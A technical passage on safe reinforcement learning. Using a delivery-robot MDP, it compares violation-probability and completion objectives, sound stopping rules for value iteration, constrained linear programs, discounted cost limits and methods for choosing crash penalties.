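As before, V_min(s) is the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve from state s. Let W_max(s) be the highest probability of completing the task. The terminal states have fixed values: V_min is 1 at c and 0 at g, while W_max is 0 at c and 1 at g. Every other state satisfies

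V_min(s) = min over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) × V_min(s′),

W_max(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) × W_max(s′),

where the sums run over all next states s′. The second equation does not have to mention violations, because a run that has crashed can't reach g afterwards.

In the delivery example, b always leads to c, so V_min(b) = 1 and W_max(b) = 0. The remaining equations, with the actions in the order short, wait, long at the depot and careful, back in s1, are

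V_min(s0) = min{0.1, V_min(s0), V_min(s1)} and V_min(s1) = min{0.02, V_min(s0)},

W_max(s0) = max{0.9, W_max(s0), W_max(s1)} and W_max(s1) = max{0.98, W_max(s0)}.

These equations have more than one solution. The first pair holds whenever V_min(s0) and V_min(s1) are the same number between 0 and 0.02. The second pair holds whenever W_max(s0) and W_max(s1) are the same number between 0.98 and 1. The loops allow these solutions because "wait" adds the condition that a value equals itself, which every number satisfies, and the loop between "long" and "back" has the same effect.

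The smallest solution is the right answer in both cases. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) characterises the maximum probability of reaching a target as the smallest solution, and the same holds for the minimum. The lowest violation probability from the depot is therefore 0, achieved by waiting forever, and the highest completion probability is 0.98, achieved by choosing "long" and then "careful".

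The two pairs of equations are equivalent, since 1 − W solves the first whenever W solves the second. They give different answers because a run that never ends counts as a success when the modeller minimises violations and as a failure when the modeller maximises completion. Kolobov and colleagues interpret 1 − W_max as the smallest probability of running into a dead end. For the delivery robot this would be 0.02, but a robot that waits forever never runs into a dead end, so their interpretation is correct only if endless waiting counts as failure.

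### Making the solution unique

The modeller can easily correct the minimum violation by using the results of the graph search to set V_min to 0 at every state in Z before solving the equations. No problematic loops remain, because Z already contains every state in which the robot could circle forever without a violation. In the delivery example, this makes V_min 0 at both s0 and s1.

Computing the maximum probability of completion needs a different fix, because a robot that circles forever has probability 0 of completing but could raise it by leaving. The depot and s1 form an end component, a set of states in which some policy can stay forever while visiting every state infinitely often. The usual transformation replaces an end component with a single state that keeps only the actions that can leave the component. Here the merged state has two actions, "short" and "careful", so the equation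 for its value has the unique solution max{0.9, 0.98} = 0.98.

Kolobov and colleagues use an algorithm that removes loops only when they cause trouble. It updates the values until they stop changing, then builds the graph of all actions that look best under those values. If it starts with a value of 1 at both s0 and s1, the actions that look best are "wait", "long" and "back", which never lead to the goal. The algorithm detects this trap, changes the values and resumes the updates.

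Loops can also lead to a bad policy even when the values are correct. With W_max equal to 0.98 at both s0 and s1, "wait" and "long" have the same value at the depot. Software that picks the first maximising action may choose "wait" every time, and the robot then delivers with probability 0 instead of 0.98. To attain the maximum, a policy must make progress towards g as well as pick actions with the highest value.

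### When to stop value iteration

Most model checkers solve the equations by value iteration. They start with 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, then repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the equations. After k rounds, the value of a state is the best probability of reaching the target within k steps. For completion from the depot, the successive values are 0, 0.9 and 0.98, the last of which is exact.

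In a larger model the values may keep rising forever, so the software needs a stopping rule. The common one is to stop when no value changes by more than a small tolerance ε in one round. But the error may still be large at that point, because thousands of further small changes may follow.

Suppose the long road has a gate that opens with probability 0.0001 at each step. "Careful" then leads to g with probability 0.000098, to b with probability 0.000002, and otherwise leaves the robot in s1. A robot that keeps trying still crashes with probability 0.02. After k rounds, value iteration estimates this policy's violation probability as 0.02 × (1 − 0.9999^k). With ε = 10⁻⁶, it stops after about 6,900 rounds and returns 0.01, half the true value. A designer with a safety threshold of 0.015 would wrongly approve the policy. Value iteration approaches a probability from below, so any error in a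 violation probability makes the policy look safer than it is.

*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) reports the same problem in two widely used model checkers, PRISM and Storm. On a small MDP where the correct maximum was 0.75, both returned 0.7248 with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. A tolerance of 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497, which is still wrong by far more than the tolerance.

Interval iteration solves this by computing a second sequence of values that bounds the true probability from above. The upper values start at 1 for every state whose probability is not already fixed, and the same equations update both sequences. The true probability always lies between the lower and upper values, so when these are less than 2ε apart, their midpoint is within ε of it. For the gate, getting within 10⁻⁶ takes about 131,000 rounds. On the small MDP of Quatmann and Katoen, the method gave a correct answer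 after roughly 300,000 iterations.

The two sequences converge to the same value only if the modeller has dealt with the loops first. In the original delivery example, the upper value for completion at the depot stays at 1 because the robot's "wait" action carries the value 1 forward. After s0 and s1 are merged, the upper value falls to 0.98 within two rounds.

Quatmann and Katoen also propose a faster way to obtain both bounds. Their method computes the probability that a run has reached the target within k steps and the probability that it is still undecided after k steps. It then uses these first k steps to bound the probability that an undecided run reaches the target later. With the slide b already counted as a violation, the gate has a single undecided state. After one step, 0.000002 of the probability has gone to a violation and 0.0001 has left the undecided state, a ratio of 0.02.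 An undecided run has the same chances at every later step, so both bounds equal 0.02 immediately. On many practical benchmarks, their method was about 20% faster on average than interval iteration.

According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), no sound stopping rule for reachability was known until a few years earlier, and all model checkers relied on best-effort rules without guarantees. Having an upper bound also lets an algorithm concentrate its updates on the states that matter most for the starting state and stop once the two bounds agree there. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) extends sound stopping to games in which two players move at the same time, a model that suits a robot facing an adversary.

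### Choosing what to optimise

Minimizing the probability of violation and maximizing the probability of completion are both well-defined goals, but neither always produces the behavior a designer wants. The first keeps the robot at the depot forever. The second sends it down the longer, safer road, but it can still wait at the depot for a hundred steps before leaving, because delays don't change the probability of completion. A penalty for each step breaks the tie between waiting and leaving immediately.

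Planning researchers traditionally solve stochastic shortest path problems, in which they minimise expected cost alone. The standard version assumes that some policy reaches the goal with probability 1. The delivery robot has no such policy, since even its best one crashes twice in a hundred runs. Kolobov and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with climbers planning an ascent of Mount Everest. If death has infinite cost and every route carries some risk of it, every policy has infinite expected cost, so the criterion can't distinguish a careful route from a reckless one.

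Their solution uses two criteria in order. The planner first maximises the probability of reaching the goal and then, among the policies that achieve this maximum, minimises the expected cost of the runs that succeed. (They also study a finite penalty for failure, which the next section takes up.)

The algorithm follows the same order. It first computes W_max and keeps only the actions that attain it, so the delivery robot loses "short", whose completion probability is 0.9. It then replaces each probability P(s, a, s′) with

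P(s, a, s′) × W_max(s′) / W_max(s),

which is the probability of moving to s′ given that the run eventually succeeds. "Careful" now leads to g with probability 0.98 × 1 / 0.98 = 1, and the slide disappears. What remains is an ordinary shortest path problem in which the goal is certain to be reachable. "Wait" survived the first stage, but each wait adds a step, so the cheapest policy is to take the long road immediately, at a cost of 2.

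This criterion ignores the cost of failed runs. Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and others proposed an alternative, "minimum cost given maximum probability", which also maximises the probability of completion first. According to *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026), this alternative counts the cost of a failing run until the goal becomes unreachable. A give-up action then ends the run, so the cost stops growing.

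Counting failed runs in the average number of steps can change which plan is best. Suppose a robot has two roads that both deliver with probability 0.98. On the first, it delivers after 2 steps with probability 0.975. Otherwise it gets lost, and at step 100 it delivers with probability 0.2 or else crashes. Every run on the second road takes 3 steps. The successful runs on the first road average (0.975 × 2 + 0.005 × 100) / 0.98 = 2.5 steps, so the first road is better under the criterion of Kolobov and colleagues. If failed runs count too, the first road averages 0.975 × 2 + 0.025 × 100 = 4.45 steps, and the second road is better. A company that pays for the robot's time whether or not it delivers should use the second calculation.

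Both criteria put completion ahead of safety. Even if a third road delivered with probability 0.97 and otherwise brought the robot safely home, under either criterion the robot would still choose a road that delivers with probability 0.98 and crashes with probability 0.02. Minimising violations first would instead make the robot wait forever. A safety threshold avoids both extremes.

### The best policy under a safety threshold

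Solving a constrained MDP means finding the policy with the lowest expected cost, or the highest expected reward, among those that satisfy a limit. Here the limit is a violation probability of at most ν. Heck and colleagues call policies that meet this limit safe, and at least one exists exactly when V_min at the starting state is at most ν.

The methods used so far can't solve this problem directly because they choose the best action in each state separately, and how much risk the robot can take in one state now depends on how much it takes in others. Linear programming optimizes the whole policy at once. Its variables are the expected number of times the robot takes each action in each state before the run ends.

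Let x_short, x_wait, x_long, x_careful and x_back be these numbers for the actions at the depot and in s1, and let x_b be the expected number of steps in the slide. With a cost of 1 per step, including the step from the slide to the crash, the program is to minimise

x_short + x_wait + x_long + x_careful + x_back + x_b

subject to

- x_short + x_wait + x_long = 1 + x_wait + x_back (visits to the depot),
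- x_careful + x_back = x_long (visits to s1),
- x_b = 0.1 × x_short + 0.02 × x_careful (visits to the slide),
- x_b ≤ ν (the safety threshold),

with no variable below 0. The first three conditions say that the robot leaves each state as often as it enters it, and the 1 stands for the start of the run. The fourth works because the crash is absorbing. A run enters it at most once, so the expected number of entries equals the probability of a violation, and each entry comes from exactly one step in the slide.

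"Wait" and "back" only add steps, so their variables are 0 in the optimum. This leaves x_long = x_careful = 1 − x_short. The violation probability is 0.02 + 0.08 × x_short, and the expected number of steps is 2.02 − 0.92 × x_short. The optimal policy therefore takes the short road as often as the threshold allows. With ν = 0.05, it takes the short road with probability 0.03 / 0.08 = 0.375, and the expected number of steps is 1.675.

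| Policy | Accepted | Violated | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait forever | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| long, then careful | 0.98 | 0.02 | 2.02 |
| short with probability 0.375, otherwise long and careful | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.675 |
| short | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The designer recovers a policy from the solution by dividing the count for each action by the total for its state. The optimal policy chooses randomly between the roads at the depot. Without randomness, the robot has to take the same road on every run, and only the long road satisfies the threshold. Memory wouldn't help, because nothing random happens before the robot commits to a road. By contrast, a memoryless policy without randomness is always enough for minimising violations alone or maximising completion alone, as Quatmann and Katoen note.

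The policy meets the threshold only on average over the coin toss. If the toss selects the short road, the robot's violation probability is 0.1, twice the limit, which makes such a policy awkward to enforce at run time.

Between ν = 0.02 and ν = 0.1, each additional percentage point of permitted risk saves 0.115 steps. Below 0.02 the program has no solution, even though waiting forever satisfies every threshold. A robot that waits forever takes infinitely many steps, and the variables can only represent finite numbers. If the solver finds no solution, the designer should check V_min before concluding that the specification is impossible.

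### When the transition probabilities are unknown

The linear program requires the true transition probabilities. Mazumdar and colleagues adapt the program to an agent that must estimate them while it acts. They call a starting state p-safe under a policy if the probability of reaching a forbidden state before a goal state is at most p, so p corresponds to ν.

The agent works in episodes and counts how often each action has led to each next state. From these counts it estimates the probability of every transition, with a margin of error that shrinks as the counts grow. Before each episode it solves a modified linear program, which can use any transition probabilities within the margins and adds a bonus to the reward of rarely tried actions. Both changes encourage exploration, but they would let the agent underestimate danger. For the safety limit, the program therefore raises each action's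 estimated chance of leading directly to a forbidden state by three times the action's total margin.

Early on, the margins are so wide that no policy passes this stricter limit, so the agent uses a baseline policy instead. In every state next to the forbidden set, the baseline chooses a known safe action with probability at least 1 − p/T, where T is an upper bound on episode length. The risk is then at most p/T per step and at most p over T steps. With p = 0.05 and T = 20, the agent has to choose the safe action at least 99.75% of the time.

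The main theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − 2w, the policy from the modified program has a violation probability of at most p. The designer chooses w, and the underlying error margins hold for all K planned episodes at once. The theorem limits the risk of each episode, so crashes can still happen during training. At p = 0.05, 100,000 episodes could include about 5,000 crashes.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions, including a known limit on episode length, which the delivery example breaks. The baseline also needs a known safe action in every state next to the forbidden set. Together, these assumptions imply that an agent can reach the goal without risk by always taking the safe actions. The delivery robot cannot do this, because even careful driving sometimes ends in a slide. The method therefore best suits tasks that the designer already knows how to complete safely,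 but where taking some risk could earn a higher reward.

The margins also shrink slowly. For a model with five states and five actions, K = 100,000 and w = 0.01, the margin formula implies that the agent has to try some action in the starting state about 28,000 times before any policy can meet a limit of p = 0.05, and it follows the baseline until then.

### Why a discounted limit is not a safety threshold

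Constrained reinforcement learning often limits the expected discounted cost instead of the probability of violation. Entering a non-accepting terminal state has a cost of 1, which is discounted to γ^t if it happens t steps after the start, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Since γ^t is at most 1, the expected discounted cost is at most the violation probability. A policy can therefore satisfy the limit even if its violation probability is far above that limit.

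The delivery robot can exploit this by waiting. With γ = 0.99, taking the short road immediately has a discounted cost of 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099, because the robot crashes one step after the slide. If it waits 68 steps first, the discounted cost falls to 0.1 × 0.99^69 ≈ 0.04998, which satisfies a limit of 0.05, but the robot still crashes with probability 0.1. It can satisfy any positive limit by waiting longer.

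The gap can be much larger in tasks that never end. Suppose a patrol robot crashes with probability 0.0005 at every step. It will eventually crash with probability 1, but its discounted cost is 0.0005 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9995) ≈ 0.048, still below 0.05. A limit on the risk per step fails for the same reason. Mazumdar and colleagues use this failure to argue for terminal states. They prove that a constant positive risk per step leads to a violation with probability 1, but their proof doesn't cover policies whose risk falls to zero, such as waiting at the depot.

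A discounted limit is exactly a limit on the violation probability of a robot that switches itself off with probability 1 − γ after every step. For γ = 0.99, such a robot runs for 100 steps on average. If the real task has a deadline of H steps, a designer can guarantee a violation probability of at most ν by setting the discounted limit to ν × γ^(H−1), because a violation at the last step counts as γ^(H−1). For H = 100, γ = 0.99 and ν = 0.05, this gives 0.0185. The converted limit is too strict for policies that crash early, since a policy whose only violations happen at the first step could crash in at most 1.85% of runs. Using an undiscounted cost for violations avoids the conversion, and the designer can still discount the reward.

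## Choosing the penalty for a violation

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single total reward and have no separate input for a safety threshold. Designers who use them usually discourage violations with a penalty, a negative reward the agent receives when it reaches a non-accepting terminal state. The agent accepts violations to save time if the penalty is too small, and may avoid the task altogether if it is too large.

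### Where the delivery robot changes its plan

Suppose each step costs the robot 1, and the step from the slide to the crash costs an additional one-off penalty L. Given the step counts and violation probabilities in the previous section's table, the expected costs are

- short: 1.1 + 0.1 × L,
- long, then careful: 2.02 + 0.02 × L.

The long road takes 0.92 more steps on average but reduces the expected penalty by 0.08 × L, where L is the penalty for a crash, so it is better only if L > 0.92 / 0.08 = 11.5. A penalty of 5 makes a crash as bad as five extra steps, so the short road is the best plan. In Kolobov and colleagues' Everest example, a finite penalty for death also makes it possible to distinguish a careful route from a reckless one, which an infinite penalty does not.

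Discounting with γ = 0.95 changes the figures. On the short road, the robot pays 1 immediately and, with probability 0.1, another 1 + L one step later. On the long road it pays 1, then 0.95, and with probability 0.02 the cost of a crash two steps after the start:

- short: 1 + 0.1 × 0.95 × (1 + L) = 1.095 + 0.095 × L,
- long, then careful: 1 + 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.95² × (1 + L) = 1.96805 + 0.01805 × L.

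The long road is now better above L = 0.87305 / 0.07695 ≈ 11.3. But waiting forever has a finite discounted loss of 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20, however large the penalty is. The long road's expected discounted loss exceeds 20 when 0.01805 × L exceeds 18.03195, that is, when L is above 999. The optimal policy is then to wait forever and never deliver a parcel.

For a general discount factor γ, the upper limit on the penalty is 50 / (1 − γ) − 1, which rises as γ approaches 1. Without discounting, waiting forever has a return of negative infinity, so no finite penalty makes it the better choice. The limit also depends on the step reward. If each step has a reward of 0 and a delivery has a reward of 1, waiting is worth 0 and the long road is worth 0.98 − 0.02 × L, so waiting is better for any penalty L above 49.

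| Rewards | Long road beats short road above | Waiting beats long road above |
|---|---|---|
| cost 1 per step, no discount | L = 11.5 | never |
| cost 1 per step, γ = 0.95 | L = 11.3 | L = 999 |
| cost 1 per step, γ = 0.99 | L = 11.5 | L = 4,999 |
| free steps, reward 1 for delivery, no discount | L = 0 | L = 49 |

No value of L reproduces the best policy under a safety threshold. With ν = 0.05, the solution to the linear program in the previous section takes the short road with probability 0.375. With a penalty instead, the robot always takes the short road if L is below 11.5 and the long one if it is above. At exactly 11.5, both roads and every mixture of them cost 2.25. The linear program's mixture is then optimal, but so is always taking the short road, which leads to crashes twice as often as the threshold allows. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows the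 same problem in a two-action example and concludes that penalties alone are a poor tool for tasks that permit some risk.

### When a violation is the cheapest way out

An agent that pays for every step gains from ending the episode early, and a violation ends it. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, illustrate this with a chain of four states. The agent starts in s0. State s1 is the unsafe ending, s3 is the goal, and s2 lies between s0 and the goal. A number p between 0 and 1 controls how unreliable the actions are:

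| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | a1 | s2 with probability 1 − p, s1 with p |
| s0 | a2 | s1 with probability 1 − p, s2 with p |
| s2 | any | s3 with probability 1 − p, s2 with p |
| s1, s3 | any | the same state |

Every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the unsafe state s1 or the goal s3. With p = 0, the agent can reach the goal in two steps, for a total of −2, or enter the unsafe state in one, for a total of −1. The optimal policy therefore enters the unsafe state with certainty, even though a safe route exists. The safe route is better only if the reward for entering s1 is below −2.

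The required penalty grows with the length of the task. If the goal were 100 steps away, the reward for entering s1 would have to be below −100. The penalty also grows with uncertainty. For p between 0 and 0.5, the agent needs 1 / (1 − p) steps on average to get from s2 to the goal, so the route through s2 is worth −1 − 1 / (1 − p), and the reward for the violation must be lower than that. At p = 0.25, it must be below about −2.33.

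A reward for finishing can discourage violations just as a penalty does. Suppose the delivery robot earns R for handing over its parcel and there is no discounting. The long road raises the probability of delivery by 0.08 and lowers the probability of a crash by the same amount, so it is better whenever R + L > 11.5, where L is the crash penalty. With R = 10, any penalty above 1.5 is enough.

Rewarding the agent for each step it survives also removes the incentive to end the episode. Simulated walking tasks often include such an "alive bonus". But the bonus creates the opposite problem, because the agent can then earn reward by doing nothing. A delivery robot with a bonus larger than its per-step penalty would stay at the depot even with no penalty for violations.

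### A bound for predictable systems

Designers rarely know the costs and probabilities of every route, so they need a penalty that works for a whole class of tasks. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive such a penalty for deterministic systems. In their example of a bad state, a car is moving too fast and is too close to a pedestrian to stop in time.

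The penalty is a reward of −C at every step after a violation, forever, rather than only once. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max. Let H be the largest possible number of steps from an action that makes a violation inevitable to the violation itself.

In the best case, an agent that takes such an action earns r_max for H steps and −C from then on. Its discounted total is at most

(r_max × (1 − γ^H) − C × γ^H) / (1 − γ).

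An agent that takes a safe action can stay safe forever, because nothing in the system is random. In the worst case it earns r_min at every step, for a total of r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better if the first total is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed 1 / 0.904 − 1, or about 0.106. A reward of −0.106 at every step has the same discounted value as a single reward of about −10.6. The bound on C rises to 1.73 with H = 100 and to about 151 with H = 500, because discounting shrinks a distant penalty while the agent collects its reward immediately.

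If the violation is immediate (H = 0), the condition becomes −C < r_min, which means that every step after a violation must have a lower reward than the worst step before it. The four-state chain breaks this condition because the agent receives −1 per step while it operates and 0 per step after it fails.

Thomas and colleagues count H from the first bad state, but their proof requires counting from one step earlier, at the action that leads there. Suppose a safe action earns 0 forever, while a dangerous one earns 1 and leads to a bad state, which earns another 1 before a violation. By their count H is 1, and with γ = 0.9 the formula gives C > 0.11. But the dangerous action remains better until C reaches about 0.23, the formula's value for H = 2. Adding one step to their H corrects the result and raises the bound on C in the example with H = 10 only from 0.106 to 0.117.

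Randomness is a more serious obstacle. In the delivery example with γ = 0.95, the rewards lie between −1 and 0, and a crash comes two steps after the robot chooses the short road. The formula then requires C > 1.11, equivalent to a one-off penalty L of about 21. With that penalty, the robot takes the long road and still crashes in 2% of runs. The proof assumes that a safe action leads to permanent safety at no risk, but here the robot can guarantee that only by never delivering.

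An appendix sketches an extension to random systems. An action counts as too risky if, even with the best behaviour afterwards, it leads to a violation with probability at least p. The extension assumes that any such action causes a violation within H steps with probability at least q, whatever the agent does next. The resulting condition is

C × (q × γ^H − p) > r_max × (1 − q × γ^H) − (1 − p) × r_min.

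A positive penalty can satisfy this only if q × γ^H is greater than p. Yet according to the appendix, q can never exceed p, which would leave no penalty that works. The extension is useful only where there is a clear gap between acceptable and unacceptable actions. The delivery robot has such a gap for p = 0.05, because the short road is the only risky action at the depot and it causes a crash within two steps with probability 0.1. With q = 0.1, C must exceed 23.6, which corresponds to a one-off penalty of about 448. This is between 11.3 and 999, so the robot takes the long road.

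Thomas and colleagues tested the deterministic version on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The cheetah violated the safety rule if its head touched the ground, and the others did if they fell over. They removed the alive bonus from the rewards so that it would not indirectly encode the safety rule. Their algorithm learns several models of the robot's dynamics and uses them to simulate ten steps ahead from states the robot has visited. It recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far.

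On average over five runs per task, the algorithm earned rewards similar to or better than those of four methods without a learned model, with a fraction of the violations during training. The same model-based method with C = 0 learned about as fast but caused more violations. Larger values of C, set by hand, reduced violations further but slowed the growth in reward.

These results support the penalty in practice, but the paper's guarantee doesn't cover the algorithm as tested. The guarantee requires a model whose predictions always include the true next state, and an agent that plans for the worst prediction. The tested version averages over its models, because planning for the worst prediction made the agent too cautious and harmed exploration.

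### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues look for the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policy safe whatever the task rewards are. Here a policy is safe if it minimises the probability of a violation from every state, even if that minimum is above zero. They use no discounting and assume that any policy that might never terminate has a value of minus infinity, which rules out waiting forever.

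Their formula depends on two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps to a terminal state, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to terminate. The controllability, κ, measures how much the choice of policy matters. For each pair of policies, find the state where their probabilities of a safe ending differ most. κ is the smallest such difference over all pairs. If rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the Minmax penalty is the smaller of R_min and

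(R_min − R_max) × D / κ.

The rewards that two policies collect before termination can differ by at most (R_max − R_min) × D. If one policy's probability of ending in a violation is at least κ higher than the other's, a penalty greater than (R_max − R_min) × D / κ outweighs any extra reward it could collect.

For the chain with p below 0.5, D is 2 and κ is 1 − 2p. The paper leaves out policies that differ only in s2 because they have identical effects; counting them would make κ zero. At p = 0 the formula gives −2, which is exact. The delivery robot has three policies that always terminate, with D = 2.1 and κ = 0.08, so the formula gives −26.25. The true switching point is −12.5, which combines the step cost of 1 and the penalty of 11.5. The Minmax penalty is therefore sufficient here but about twice as large as necessary.

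The main theorem of the 2023 version makes a stronger claim, that any reward above the Minmax penalty leads to an unsafe optimal policy for every task. This is false, as the chain shows. If p = 0 and the last step into the goal has a reward of 10, the safe route is worth −1 + 10 = 9, so the agent prefers it even if entering s1 has only the ordinary reward of −1. But the rewards then range from −1 to 10, and the formula gives −11 × 2 / 1 = −22. Every reward between −22 and 9 for entering s1 contradicts the theorem.

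The formula can differ from the true switching point without a large goal reward. With the original rewards and p = 0.25, it gives −4, but the true switching point is −2.33, so a reward of −3 already makes a1 the better action. The paper's experiments also suggest a mismatch. When p is close to 0.5, a milder penalty that leaves out the diameter still produced safe policies, which should be impossible under the theorem. The paper describes this result as unexpected.

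Later versions no longer give an exact formula. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that works regardless of the task rewards, and proves only a lower and an upper bound for it. It also shows that estimating this penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient general method probably exists. Under the new definition, a milder penalty fails for at least one task, rather than for every task. In the chain with p = 0 and rewards between −1 and 10, the worst possible task needs a penalty just below −2, whereas the old formula gives −22.

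### Learning the penalty during training

Computing D and κ requires comparing all policies, so in the 2023 paper the agent instead tracks the lowest and highest rewards it has received and the lowest and highest state values it has estimated. The penalty is either the lowest value minus the highest value or the lowest reward, whichever is smaller. It replaces the reward whenever the agent enters an unsafe state. The method works with any algorithm that estimates state values. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) still uses the difference between the highest and lowest values as the penalty. Its abstract calls the rule simple and effective but does not call the penalty exact.

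The shortcut omits κ, in effect setting it to 1. This is reasonable for a deterministic environment but can fail in a random one. Suppose the delivery robot receives a reward of −1 per step and 0 for delivering, and its value estimates are accurate. Its highest value is 0. While it takes the short road, its lowest value x satisfies x = −1 + 0.1 × x, so the penalty settles at about −1.11. The penalty would have to reach −12.5 for the robot to change its route, so it keeps taking the short road. Noise in the estimates lowers the penalty somewhat, because the agent stores the lowest value it has ever seen, but the penalty is not guaranteed to fall far enough.

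With a positive delivery reward, the opposite happens and the penalty falls without limit. If the highest value is 9, the penalty is always 9 below the lowest value. Every slide ends in a crash, so the estimated value of the slide state moves towards the penalty and becomes the new lowest value, which lowers the penalty again. Each slide repeats this cycle. Without discounting, this mainly slows learning, but with discounting, the penalty would eventually be so low that waiting is better than delivering.

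The published experiments are more favourable. In a small grid, an agent had to walk around a wall to a goal while avoiding lava. It received a reward of 1 at the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and a random action replaced its choice with probability 0.25. With fixed penalties between 0 and −5, small ones led the agent into the lava and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. It grew when the actions became less reliable, as it should. The failure rate also rose, but the agent started next to the lava, so no policy could have avoided failures entirely.

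The researchers then tested the learned penalty in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. In a harder version of one task, a robot had to reach a series of goals among obstacles, and any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. They compared a standard algorithm, TRPO, with and without the learned penalty, and added two methods for constrained MDPs with a cost limit of zero. The three methods without the learned penalty collected high rewards in short episodes that often ended in collisions. TRPO with the learned penalty failed far less often and still reached its goals, although its total reward was lower. In a simpler task with one large pillar, making the actions noisier had little effect on the failure rate of TRPO with the learned penalty.

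Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that the method covers only violations that end the episode and treats every violation as equally bad. They suggest weighting the penalty for milder harms, such as breaking a vase, but did not test this.

### Why a larger penalty can be harmless

Massiani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a designer cannot set the penalty too high, even though the example of the waiting robot suggests that this is easy to do. They call a state viable if some policy avoids failure from it forever. They consider systems without randomness in which the agent discounts its rewards and every non-viable state leads to failure within T steps. The goal is to earn as much reward as possible while never failing from a viable state.

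A theorem guarantees a finite threshold L* such that every penalty L above it makes the optimal policy both safe and as good as the best safe policy. The proof compares the values of bad and viable states. An agent in a bad state incurs the penalty within T steps, so its value is at most the rewards it can collect before then minus L × γ^T. Raising L lowers this bound without limit. The value of a viable state is at least the best safe policy's return, which doesn't depend on L because a safe policy never incurs the penalty. Leaving the viable states is therefore always a mistake once L is large enough, and raising L further doesn't change the return of an agent that never fails.

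In discrete time, their threshold is

L* = [r_bad × (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (r_leave − r_stay) / γ − V_safe] / γ^T.

Here r_bad is the highest reward in a bad state, r_leave is the highest reward for an action that leads to a bad state, and r_stay is the lowest reward for an action that leads to a viable state. V_safe is the lowest value of the best safe policy over all viable states. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and T = 10, L* is at most about 12.7. The corrected bound of Thomas and colleagues gives a similar one-off penalty of 11.7 in the same situation.

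The minimum penalty can be very large if failure comes slowly. In one example, a robot gets negative reward while it is on a shelf, except at the far end, and positive reward while it falls. The shelf takes five units of time to cross, and rewards lose about 63% of their value per unit. If the fall lasts one unit of time, the penalty for hitting the floor must exceed 4.4. If it lasts five units, the penalty must exceed about 295. Penalising the robot when it leaves the shelf would avoid this growth, but the designer would have to know where the bad states begin.

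The other rewards also affect L*. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must hold a given height without crashing or drifting out of radio range. With a reward of 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough. They then rewarded the satellite for being near the right height, whatever its speed. A satellite that passes the target too fast to recover still receives this reward, so the required penalty rose to 111. Subtracting reward for high speed and thrust raised it to 136, because some safe manoeuvres need both.

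These results are consistent with the robot's waiting, because "harmless" refers to the best policy among those that never fail. If careful driving on the long road were perfectly safe, the delivery robot would satisfy the theorem's conditions. With γ = 0.95, the long road would have a discounted cost of 1.95 under any penalty, and waiting forever, at 20, would always be worse. In the actual example every delivery carries some risk, so the best policy with zero risk is to stay off the road forever. A penalty above 999 makes this policy optimal. The policy correctly solves the zero-risk problem, but that is the wrong problem to solve for a designer who would accept a crash in 2% of runs.

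Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to random systems if some policy can avoid failure under every disturbance. The delivery robot can do this only by giving up its task. Where no such policy exists, they recommend a limit on risk and expect penalties to make the agent's behaviour worse. It is also unknown whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network approximates the values. They favour the smallest penalty that works, since a very large one can hamper exploration and cause numerical problems.

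### Agents that randomise on purpose

Many current algorithms add an entropy bonus to the reward to keep the agent trying different actions during training. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions, and a parameter called the temperature, α, sets the size of the bonus. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) examined the bonus's effect on penalties in *Viability of Future Actions*, again for deterministic systems.

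With an entropy bonus weighted by a temperature α, no finite penalty makes the optimal policy perfectly safe, because the policy gives every action a positive probability, including those that lead to a bad state. If a dangerous action is worth Δ less than a safe one, the agent takes it exp(−Δ/α) times as often. For the dangerous action to be a thousand times rarer, Δ must be 6.9 at α = 1 and 69 at α = 10. The penalty therefore has to grow with the temperature to keep dangerous actions equally rare.

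The paper instead proves the weaker guarantee that, for any δ > 0, a large enough penalty keeps the probability of each dangerous action below δ in every viable state. This limit applies to a single decision, so the risk adds up over a long run. An agent that takes a dangerous action with probability 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps does so at least once with probability 0.63. To avoid this, the paper proposes always taking the most likely action after training. If the penalty exceeds some finite threshold, this policy is completely safe.

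The entropy bonus can also make the trained agent more robust. Next to a cliff, an agent with four possible moves has only three safe ones, so it can earn a smaller entropy bonus there than in the open and tends to keep its distance. In a grid with a cliff along one edge, the agent took longer routes further from the edge at higher temperatures. But with the penalty held fixed, raising the temperature far enough made the policy unsafe again.

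Massiani and colleagues then trained agents without disturbances and tested them under random noise, with each agent taking its most likely action, over 100 episodes per temperature. One task was to lean a pendulum towards an angle of 40 degrees, where its motor was too weak to bring it back upright. With a penalty of 90 for tipping past 90 degrees, all agents stopped short of the target. Those trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright and withstood stronger noise.

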